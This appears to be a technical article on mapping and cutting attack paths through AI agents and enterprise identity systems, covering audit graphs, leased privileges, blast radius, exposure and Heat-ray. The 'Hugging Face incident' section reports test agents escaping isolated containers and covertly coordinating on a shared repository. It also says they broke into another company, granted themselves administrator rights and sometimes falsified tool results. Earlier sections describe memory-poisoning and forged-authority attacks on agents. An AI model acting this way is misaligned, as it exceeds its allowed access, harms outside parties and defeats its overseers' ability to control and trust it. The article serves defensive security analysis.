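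The company could also update the graph from logs, adding an edge when it sees a credential pass through R. This produces few false paths, since the credential was actually there, but the manager may already have used it by the time anyone sees the new edge. As Surapani and colleagues point out, logs support an audit but can't prevent an irreversible action. Logging can also create new edges. If the log stores R's answers in full, it contains the credential too, and anyone with read access to the log can take over DEPLOY.

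Hypothetical edges are the best starting point for R because they can show before deployment that DEPLOY's credential is worth replacing. The company still needs scans and logs for the credentials it can't replace.

### Agent-BOM

To update a graph from logs, a program has to connect what an agent did with what it had available. In May 2026, Li, Zhang and colleagues proposed a graph structure for this, Agent-BOM, in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*. (A bill of materials, or BOM, is a list of the components in a product.) The graph's static layer contains the agent's model, prompts, code, tools, installed skills and long-term memory. Its run-time layer has nodes for inputs, goals, context, reasoning, decisions, actions and observations. Some edges join the two layers, such as one from an action to the tool it invoked, and others record messages and delegation between agents. Node and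 edge attributes record details such as where a text came from and whether a user confirmed an action.

Construction takes four steps:

1. Before the agent starts, a program collects the static nodes from its code and settings.
2. During the run, the program converts logs of model calls, tool calls and file access into run-time nodes.
3. Extra recording code in the agent's software captures what ordinary logs leave out, such as how the software assembled the text that the model received.
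4. The program connects the nodes and attaches the attributes.

Each audit rule has a starting point, a search backwards for the cause, a search forwards for the effects, and a set of conditions. Li and colleagues wrote ten rules, one for each of the main risks to agents listed by OWASP, a software security organisation. The rule for privilege abuse, for example, starts from a reasoning step in which the agent assumes an unverified permission. It searches backwards for a source such as forged text or poisoned memory, and forwards for a high-privilege action outside the agent's permitted scope. If it finds both, it reports a violation.

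Li and colleagues tested the rules on four attacks against OpenClaw, an agent program with access to files, e-mail and other tools. In the first, the agent stored a disguised deletion command in its long-term memory and carried it out in a later session. In the second, a weather forecast add-on secretly sent out local files. In the third, a tampered message spread the wrong task through a group of three agents. In the fourth, an agent with forged authority got another agent to send e-mail without the user's confirmation. The audit reconstructed all four chains. However, Li and colleagues staged these attacks to match the ten risks, and they describe no tests on harmless runs. The results show that the graph can represent such attacks, but they don't measure how often the rules would miss one or raise a false alarm.

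An edge in Agent-BOM usually means that something happened, whereas a traversable edge means that something could happen. Agent-BOM could record that R read the notes and that they entered its context, but its rule for privilege abuse would not match, because R has not used the credential. An auditor would need another rule that adds a traversable edge from the agent to the identity for any observation containing a credential. Agent-BOM's structure allows such a rule, but it would work only if the recording code captured what R read. Li and colleagues also assume that an attacker cannot tamper with the recordings.

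### Least privilege that changes with the plan

Parkinson and colleagues would rather give an agent little authority at the start and let it ask for more. Their October 2026 proposal, *elastic least privilege*, sets three limits. The *baseline* is what the agent always holds, the *envelope* is everything it may request, and the *ceiling* forbids certain combinations altogether. Anything above the baseline is a lease that expires, in their example after at most 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing. While the agent holds it, the lease uses up a budget that refills slowly:

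cost per minute = s × (the sum of h × w over all current leases)

Here w is the power of each lease (1 for reading, 3 for writing, 9 for administering), and h starts at 1 and rises if the agent has made many recent requests. The factor s rises as the session gets closer to a forbidden combination. For a combination with three parts, s is 1.5 after the agent has touched one part and 3 after it has touched two, and the system refuses the third.

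Suppose the ceiling forbids combining untrusted text, sensitive data, and the ability to send data out or change something. An agent that has read public issues would use 1.5 units of its budget per minute to read the code in a public repository. It would use 12 to write there as well, because s doubles and the total power rises from 1 to 4. The agent's planner receives these rates and can give up a lease it no longer needs. A separate program issues the credentials and enforces the budget, so the limits are meant to hold even if an attacker controls the model. This is still a design. The published example is a simulation with illustrative parameters, and nobody knows yet whether planners would respond to the rates.

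Leasing authority has a limited effect on an attack-path graph. In the invented deployment, B could lease DEPLOY for a few minutes whenever it publishes software, instead of holding the credential permanently. But a malicious script running as B could probably request the lease too, so the graph should include everything in B's envelope, and the path from T to ADMIN remains. Keeping the lease short does not help much, because replacing the function's code may take only seconds. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that their budget limits how much authority an agent holds and for how long, but not the harm the agent can do.

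The ceiling can remove edges, but the example given would not remove this one, because running a script based on public text and then changing a function's code involves only two of the three forbidden properties. To remove it, the company would have to add a rule that denies DEPLOY to any session that has run a script from W. B could then publish software in a separate session, provided the script had left nothing behind for that session to read.

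One of an auditor's jobs in a system that leases authority to agents is to review the log of leases. If an agent has requested the same authority in most of its recent tasks, the system proposes adding that authority to the agent's baseline. It also proposes removing any authority the agent never uses. The owner decides whether to accept these proposals. Parkinson and colleagues warn that frequent use shows that an agent needs the authority but doesn't show that permanent access is safe, and that many small additions can add up to far too much authority.

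The second job is to check the assumptions behind the limits:

- Everything the agent can do passes through the program that issues credentials.
- The baseline respects the ceiling.
- The labels for untrusted text, sensitive data and outside channels are correct.
- Credentials expire on time and can be revoked quickly.

Parkinson and colleagues consider the first the most demanding, and R violates it. Nobody leased DEPLOY to R, so the log would show R at its baseline with a full budget, even though R has a path to ADMIN. An auditor would still need an attack-path graph to look for routes that bypass the issuer.

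### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI gained authority in several of these ways within a few days. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, and ran the agents in containers it intended to isolate from one another and from the internet. The agents communicated with one another, reached the internet, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this activity to an internal research model.

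The agents' first communication channel was a repository from which they installed software packages. To post a message there, an agent needed only the permissions for installing packages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the repository as a message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in the attack. Two investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI.

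The attack-path graph should have included a content edge for the board, because agents could influence one another there without needing each other's credentials. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. METR sampled 30 agents and found that nine had received assignments that came from a single coordinating agent.

The agents' other links are known mainly from OpenAI's technical report, which METR did not try to confirm. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) independently describes control of a machine, stolen cloud and cluster credentials, and movement into several internal clusters. The following table compares the main links with what a graph of the configuration could have contained beforehand:

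| Link | In an earlier configuration graph? |
|---|---|
| From agent to agent through the package repository | Yes, if it recorded what agents could write there and who could read it |
| From an agent to administrator rights over the repository | No, because the agents used previously unknown flaws |
| From the repository's administrators to the account it runs under | Yes, because administrators can install plug-ins that the repository runs |
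| From the repository to the internet | Partly, since it fetched packages from outside, but the agents used it to reach other sites |
| From a public dataset to the accounts of Hugging Face users | Not in OpenAI's graph, though Hugging Face could have scanned the dataset for the 14 credentials |
| From a Hugging Face user to the machines that process uploaded datasets | Only as a flow of data, which flaws in the processing turned into control |
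| From one of those machines to other Kubernetes clusters | Probably, since the agents used a service account's token and a stored Secret |
| From stolen production credentials to the VPN, cloud accounts, code and messaging | Yes, if the collector had matched each credential to what it unlocks |
| From later agents to administrator rights over OpenAI's repository | No, because they used key material that earlier agents had left behind |

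Several of these links are ordinary edges like those KubeHound or BloodHound draws. Once inside Hugging Face, the agents went from one processing machine to administrative access in several clusters in under 13 hours, mostly by using existing credentials and permissions. A graph search starting from that machine might have found much of the route in advance.

A search starting from OpenAI's agents would not have found the route into Hugging Face. The graph would have stopped at each unknown flaw, and neither company had a reason to map the other's systems. Even a complete map of network connections would have missed the entry. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's finding that the outside computer the agents worked from had no direct network path to its cluster. The agents got in by uploading datasets for the cluster to process.

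The last row of the table is the hardest for any snapshot to capture. On 19 July, agents in a separate test found key material and code that others had left in a readable part of the repository, and used it to make themselves administrators. The credential was not there when the test environment was designed, and the agents that found it had played no part in obtaining it. Agents had also created new principals, including 22 administrator accounts that OpenAI's staff removed when they intervened.

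### Audits made only before deployment

An audit before deployment can find paths that depend on settings, as several of the links above did. But a result of "no path" should list the events that would invalidate it, such as a new tool, a new shared store or a credential in data that an agent reads. OpenAI similarly concludes that establishing security guarantees once is not enough, because several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks can create gaps.

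Repeating the audit would not have been enough here. On 6 July, after an earlier break-in, OpenAI replaced the repository with a rebuilt one and stopped giving new agents a shared credential for it. Agents reached the internet through the new repository less than two days later. A new snapshot on 7 July would have omitted the old edge, but it could not have included a flaw that nobody had found.

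Hypothetical edges would have helped more. If an auditor assumes that an agent can take over any shared service it can contact, the graph shows the path from the agents through the repository to the internet before anyone knows of a flaw. There are usually few such services, so this adds far fewer edges than assuming that any credential could be in any database. Some of the paths will be false, but the assumption seems reasonable for agents that can find new flaws by themselves. OpenAI's new design for its research systems similarly assumes that any single workload, service or machine may be compromised.

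The remaining edges will appear only at run time, and the agents must not be able to alter the records that reveal them. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained tool results that agents had falsified, though only in small tests. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, so the two accounts may concern different records. Reading the records is also expensive. METR used about $400,000 worth of model calls to analyse some 1,300 transcripts and the message board, and had to leave much of the work to AI agents that it says are often unreliable. A company that wants to update its graph from logs would do better to record logins, new accounts and new credentials in the systems that issue them, where the entries are short and are not written by the agent's own container.

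## Measuring exposure and blast radius

A company with a complete graph still has to decide what to repair first. In the invented deployment, a single chain leads from outsider O to ADMIN, and the place to cut it is obvious. A real network may have thousands of chains, so its administrators need a way to rank agents and accounts by the harm their takeover would do, and repairs by how much of that harm they prevent.

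### Reach from one starting point

The simplest measure is the size of the reachable set, |R(s)|. For triage agent T, the set contains six nodes: T, W, B, DEPLOY, the function and ADMIN. Four of these are principals, and the set would contain only those four if the graph represented W and the function as edges. Sizes are therefore comparable only between graphs drawn in the same way.

Size is also a poor guide to harm. ADMIN and report agent R can each take over nobody else, so both score 1, although ADMIN administers the company's whole cloud account. A weighted *blast radius* corrects this:

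BR(s) = the sum of w(a) over every permission a in A(s)

Here A(s) is the reachable authority of s, and w(a) is the harm that someone could do with permission a. A(s) is a union, so a permission that two principals share counts only once. Suppose that the company scores each principal's own permissions as follows, and that none of them overlap:

| Starting point | Weight of its own permissions | Principals in its reachable set | Weighted blast radius |
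|---|---|---|---|
| O | 0 | 5 | 116 |
| T | 1 | 4 | 116 |
| B | 5 | 3 | 115 |
| DEPLOY | 10 | 2 | 110 |
| ADMIN | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| R | 30 | 1 | 30 |

O has no account but scores higher than ADMIN because O can reach everything ADMIN may do and a little more. The score measures the worst case and does not account for its likelihood. O must first steer T, while someone who controls ADMIN needs no further step.

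The weights are judgements that no collector can supply. If the company weighted a leak of its sales figures at 150 instead of 30, R would move from the bottom of the table to the top without any change to the graph. It helps to work out how far a weight can move before the ranking changes. T stays ahead of R as long as the weight for the sales figures is below 116, so a rough estimate is enough unless it is close to 116.

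Path length, d(s, t), is the smallest number of edges on any path from s to t. T is five edges from ADMIN, or three if the graph leaves out W and the function. A shorter path is not always more likely to work. If edges work independently, a two-edge path whose edges each work half the time succeeds 25% of the time, while a five-edge path whose edges each work 90% of the time succeeds 59% of the time. An analyst who knows the probability p(e) of each edge can set its length to −log p(e) and use an ordinary shortest-path search to find the path most likely to work. But someone has to estimate those probabilities, and for content edges they vary with the attacker and the task.

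### Exposure and cuts

*Exposure* looks at the same graph from the other end. For a critical asset t and a set S of possible starting points other than t, it is the share of S that can reach t:

E(t) = |{s in S : t is in R(s)}| / |S|

With O included, ADMIN has five possible starting points. O, T, B and DEPLOY can all reach it and R cannot, so its exposure is 4/5, or 80%. (If R had found the credential for DEPLOY that an engineer pasted into database D, it would be 100%.)

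A *cut* is a set of edges whose removal leaves no path from a chosen starting point to a chosen target. If c(e) is the cost of removing edge e, the minimum cut is the cut C with the smallest total cost:

minimum cut = the smallest possible sum of c(e) over all e in C

Removing any one edge of the chain separates O from ADMIN. If every edge cost the same, the minimum cut would be 1 and would give no reason to prefer one repair to another. Exposure does distinguish them:

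| Repair | Who can still reach ADMIN | Exposure | Work it might stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | O, T, B, DEPLOY | 4/5 | None |
| Stop T from reading public issues | T, B, DEPLOY | 3/5 | All of T's work |
| Stop B from running what T writes | B, DEPLOY | 2/5 | Testing, unless another identity runs the scripts |
| Take DEPLOY's credential away from B | DEPLOY | 1/5 | Publishing new versions |
| Stop DEPLOY from changing the function | None | 0/5 | Updates to the function |

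The last repair has the best score, but if the company uses DEPLOY to update the function, it would need another way to do so. The repair in the third row is probably the best place to start, because it would have little downside and protects ADMIN from the only starting point that belongs to outsiders.

These percentages depend heavily on the choice of S. If the company counted 10,000 outsiders separately instead of as one node, ADMIN's exposure would be nearly 100% before the repair in the third row and 0.02% after it (2 of 10,004). The company could therefore report the same repair as halving exposure or almost eliminating it.

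An incomplete list of group members distorts the measure too. *Yes, Active Directory Attack Paths are THIS Bad for Everyone* (Kohler, 2022) describes a network where the directory showed 31 principals in a local administrators group. Some were groups that contained other groups, and in total, 733,415 users had administrator rights.

The definition of exposure varies between tools. BloodHound Enterprise's choke point view shows the number of exposed principals for each category of finding, according to SpecterOps. In *From Access to Attack Paths*, Atkinson (2025) says an identity's exposure reflects the number, type and length of the paths that lead to it. Two principals with the same exposure under the formula above could have different exposure under Atkinson's definition.

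### Why counts of paths mislead

Kohler, who worked at SpecterOps, writes that an organisation with about 1,000 endpoints typically has millions, if not billions, of attack paths. A small amount of duplication can produce such numbers. Suppose a route to the domain has 20 stages, and at each stage an attacker can go through either of two groups. Those 40 groups create 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, paths.

If an administrator withdraws one group's rights, 524,288 paths disappear, but exposure stays the same because everyone who could reach the domain before can still reach it through the other group at that stage. Withdrawing the second group's rights as well removes the other 524,288 paths, and this equally large reduction does lower exposure because it closes the route.

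The minimum cut better reflects the work involved. If every edge takes the same effort to remove, it equals the largest number of paths that share no edges. In this example it is two, which is far more useful to the administrator than 1,048,576.

SpecterOps' *State of Attack Path Management* (2025) argues that identity risk depends on how many paths lead to a sensitive role and how feasible they are to follow. Feasibility does matter, and so does the number of paths if it counts only independent ones. SpecterOps' *See Your Enterprise Like an Attacker* reports that cutting one choke point, a place where many paths meet, severs more than 17,000 paths on average. That would be 1.7% of a million paths or 0.0017% of a billion, and neither percentage shows whether anyone lost access to a critical asset. Duplicate machines and applications also inflate path counts, as they did in KubeHound's demonstration.

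### Heat-ray

To find the cheapest cut, someone has to know what each edge would cost to remove, and nobody can assign costs to millions of edges by hand. In 2009, Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, in *Heat-ray*, presented a system that learns the costs from an administrator's decisions. They tested it on records from one large organisation, covering eight and a half days in March 2007:

| Part of the graph | Number |
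|---|---|
| Machines | 197,631 |
| Accounts | 91,563 |
| Security groups | 62,725 |
| Edges from group membership | 3,695,878 |
| Edges from administrator rights | 689,502 |
| Edges from logins | 130,796 |
| All edges | 4,516,176 |

Dunagan and colleagues counted the starting machines from which an intruder could reach more than 1,000 others. They used this measure, rather than choosing a critical asset to protect, because they considered it unacceptable for an intruder to take over a large number of ordinary desktops. In a sample of 1,000 machines on which somebody had logged in, 981 exceeded the threshold.

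Without a single target, a minimum cut is of little use. Heat-ray looks for a *sparsest cut* instead, which has the lowest cost for each pair of machines that it separates:

sparsity of C = (the sum of c(e) over all e in C) / (the number of machine pairs that C separates)

Suppose one edge is the only route from a cluster of 100 machines to another cluster of 100, so removing it separates 10,000 pairs. Another edge is the only route from those 200 machines to a single isolated one, so removing it separates 200 pairs. If the two edges are equally hard to remove, the first is 50 times better to remove. Finding the exact optimum is impractical on a large graph, so Heat-ray approximates it by sampling shortest paths and counting how many cross each edge. It follows only one shortest path for each sampled pair, so duplicate routes do not inflate its scores as they would inflate a count of all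 paths.

Each round of Heat-ray then has three steps:

1. The system proposes 900 changes: 300 single edges, 300 sets of edges that lead into one node, and 300 sets that lead out of one.
2. The administrator marks proposals as "should be cut" or "should be kept", or gives no opinion.
3. A learning algorithm adjusts the estimated cost of every edge in the graph. If the administrator agreed to cut an edge, its cost should be lower than the benefit of cutting it. If the administrator kept the edge, its cost should be higher.

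Heat-ray calculates an edge's cost as a weighted sum of 12 simple counts, such as how many accounts, groups and machines point to the node where the edge starts. It has no information about what a server is for, so it uses these counts to infer which rights people are likely to need.

The results, with three simpler rules for comparison, were:

| Changes made to the graph | Starting machines, per 1,000, that reach over 1,000 others |
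|---|---|
| None | 981 |
| One round of Heat-ray | 453 |
| Ten rounds of Heat-ray | 41 |
| Withdraw administrator rights from groups with many members and many machines | Over 503 |
| Limit powerful accounts to one machine each | Over 776 |
| Both of these rules | Over 240 |

The first round needed only 78 changes. Nine removed administrator rights from large groups, some with thousands of members, and the other 69 changed automated scripts so they no longer exposed a powerful account's credentials on every machine they ran on. From the third round on, most changes stopped powerful accounts from logging in where they did not need to.

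Learning the edge costs contributed less than the graph cut. When Dunagan and colleagues gave every edge the same cost, the number of dangerous starting machines was on average only 2.6% higher than with learned costs over the first two rounds. It was 21.4% higher over the next six, when good repairs were harder to find, and 7% higher over the last two.

Heat-ray discards the time of each login, in effect assuming that everyone will keep logging in to the same machines. This exaggerates what an intruder can do in a given week. But when Dunagan and colleagues assumed the opposite, that credentials disappear immediately after a login and no login ever recurs, an intruder starting from a typical machine (the median of 100) could still take over more than 700 others within a day and more than 1,000 within four days.

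The fall from 981 to 41 was measured on an edited graph. Dunagan and colleagues seem to have judged the proposed edits themselves, using guidelines they had worked out with the organisation's administrators. They went through 9,000 proposals in under three hours, little more than a second each, and accepted 1,745. That is enough time to apply a rule, but an administrator who had to ask a server's owner whether a group still needed access would take much longer, and would sometimes get a different answer. The organisation did fix some of the problems they found, but the experiment did not measure the network again afterwards. It also covered only one organisation, because few would hand over what is in effect a map for attacking them.

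### Later ways to choose a cut

Reachability treats every path as equally open to an attacker. *D²M* (Freitas, Wicker and colleagues, 2020) instead estimates how often a simulated attacker would succeed. Its graphs are built from login records at Microsoft and Los Alamos National Laboratory, with up to 223,399 logins. The attacker starts on a random machine that holds only an ordinary user's credentials. In the simplest strategy, the attacker usually picks a neighbouring machine at random. The attacker can enter that machine if the credentials on it are at most one level above the best ones collected so far, and succeeds on reaching the domain controller. Running the simulation many times gives a probability of success for the network as a whole.

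The login records did not include credential levels, so Freitas and colleagues assigned them at random. They put domain administrators' credentials on 5% of machines in their badly managed network and on 1.25% in their well managed one. They also had to guess which machine was the domain controller, and chose the one with the highest PageRank, a score based on incoming connections. Because the privileges that determine how far an attacker gets are assumed, even though the connections are real, the method is better for comparing policies on one network than for judging how vulnerable that network is.

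Other researchers have studied which edges to remove when a defender can make only a few changes. Ngo reviews several such methods. In 2022, Guo and colleagues published algorithms that try to lengthen the shortest path to privileged accounts. In 2024, Zhang, Ward and Nguyen minimised the number of nodes that can reach a domain administrator, which is effectively a measure of exposure. The two goals can lead to different repairs, because a longer path gives a defender more chances to notice an intruder but may leave just as many nodes able to reach those accounts.

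According to Ngo, most of these methods assume that the administrator's answer about every edge is known in advance. In Ngo's *adaptive path removal*, the program shows the administrator one complete attack path, the administrator picks an edge on it to remove, and the program chooses the next path based on that answer. It stops when no path remains or when it reaches its limit on questions. For O's chain, one question would be enough, and an administrator who saw the whole path would probably choose the edge from W to B. With an earlier method that asked about one edge at a time, the first question might have been whether B could do without DEPLOY's credential, and a "no" would have provided little information.

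It is hard to choose paths that keep the expected number of questions low. Ngo proves that finding the best strategy is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting all the solutions to problems that are already hard to solve, so large graphs need approximations. With enough questions, the method removes every path if each one contains an edge the administrator is willing to give up. Ngo acknowledges that complete separation is often infeasible because some permissions have to stay or the organisation can't make that many changes.

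In a second method from Ngo, the administrator decides on one edge at a time. The program describes each edge by its security context and also applies the decision to edges with similar or higher risk. This resembles Heat-ray's learning, with features chosen to reflect what an administrator might care about. In the experiments, mathematical functions supplied the administrator's decisions. Real administrators may be less consistent. For example, one may refuse to remove a risky permission because a single important customer depends on it.

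### Where the 70% figure comes from

Ngo's thesis also repeats the claim that about 70% of users in "surveyed networks" have a path to Tier Zero, the accounts and machines that control everything else in an Active Directory network. Ngo cites *The Risk of Identity Attack Paths*, a Cyber Defense Magazine article by Jared Atkinson of SpecterOps. The article gives the figure as an average of over 70% of users in a domain and does not mention a survey. It refers to random sampling for two other statistics, but not for this one.

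The figure also appears in two SpecterOps marketing data sheets, one for BloodHound Enterprise from March (SpecterOps, 2025) and one from December (SpecterOps, 2025). Atkinson's sponsored article of August 2025 comes closest to describing the sample. It gives the 70% just after a statement about every BloodHound Enterprise deployment to date, so the figure probably comes from the company's own customers. Atkinson does not say how many customers there were, when the measurements were taken or how the average was calculated.

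This average may be unrepresentative. Organisations that buy a tool for finding attack paths may be more worried or better funded than most. The average may also depend on whether SpecterOps measured them before or after they began repairs, since it claims that customers reduce their risk by an average of 35% in the first 30 days. The definition also changes between versions. In the August article, the percentage covers only users without privileges, and the target can be any "high-value target", including a business-critical system that might be outside Tier Zero.

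Even a correct average may describe few actual networks. Nearly every account in a Windows domain belongs to the group Domain Users, so one careless permission granted to that group exposes almost every user. If seven domains out of ten had such a mistake and the other three had almost no exposed users, the average would be about 70%, although no domain would be near that figure. The magazine article also reports that misconfigured certificate services let over half of users, on average, take over the enterprise in a single attack, which is consistent with this pattern.

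Atkinson takes the 70% to mean a seven-in-ten chance that phishing a random user leads to full compromise. That would follow only if every exposed user had a path that worked, the attacker found it, and nobody intervened. If each exposed user had one path of five edges, and each edge worked 95% of the time, the chance would be about 54% (0.7 × 0.95⁵) even with no defenders.

High exposure may well be common. Heat-ray found a similar result in the one organisation it studied, where almost any machine was a good place to start an attack. But the 70% figure comes from a vendor's undisclosed sample, so a company that wants to know its own exposure should compute it.

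### A limit for each agent

For agents, a company might prefer to limit in advance how much damage any one of them could do if compromised. The natural way to do this is to cap the weight of each agent's own permissions, which we could call its *direct radius*. Its *effective radius* is the weighted blast radius defined earlier, which includes everything it can reach through others.

Suppose the company sets the cap at 30. With the weights used above, T's direct radius is 1, B's is 15 (its own 5, plus 10 for the DEPLOY credential it holds) and R's is 30, so all three comply. But an attacker who takes over T can do up to 116 units of harm, which is T's effective radius and almost four times the cap.

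The argument for containment depends on the unstated premise that no traversable edge leads from an agent to anything beyond the permissions already counted for it. If that is true, the agent's effective radius equals its direct radius, and the cap holds. DEPLOY's edge to the function breaks this premise, and so does workspace W. If the company stops DEPLOY from changing the function, B's effective radius falls to 15, the same as its direct radius. T's falls to 16, although its own permissions are still worth only 1, because T can write what B will run.

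Suppose two agents each have a direct blast radius of 30 and share a folder where each can write instructions that the other will follow. Whoever controls either agent controls both, and can do 60 units of harm if their permissions don't overlap. This total stays below the cap only because the numbers are small. With ten such agents sharing the folder, it could reach 300. A containment guarantee for separate agents therefore does not hold when they can write instructions for each other in a shared resource.

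There are at least three ways to restore it:

- **Cap the effective radius.** This gives the right answer for whatever the graph contains. However, one team could put another team's agent over the limit by giving a new permission to an agent further down the chain.
- **Give one cap to a group of agents.** Agents that can all take control of one another have the same reachable set, so it makes sense to treat them as a single unit. The company then has to decide how to divide the allowance.
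- **Stop the resource from passing on control.** If the readers accept only, say, a list of bug numbers in a fixed format, agents can share the folder without an edge between them. T and B could not work this way, because B's task is to run T's scripts.

Metering each agent separately, as Parkinson and colleagues propose, leaves the same gap, because what B does with T's script doesn't count against T's budget.

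More agents can also be using a shared resource than its owner expects, sometimes many more. In the Hugging Face incident, about 700 agents joined the attack after meeting on a shared repository. If each agent had its own harm cap and their permissions had not overlapped, together they could have done about 700 times the harm allowed for one.
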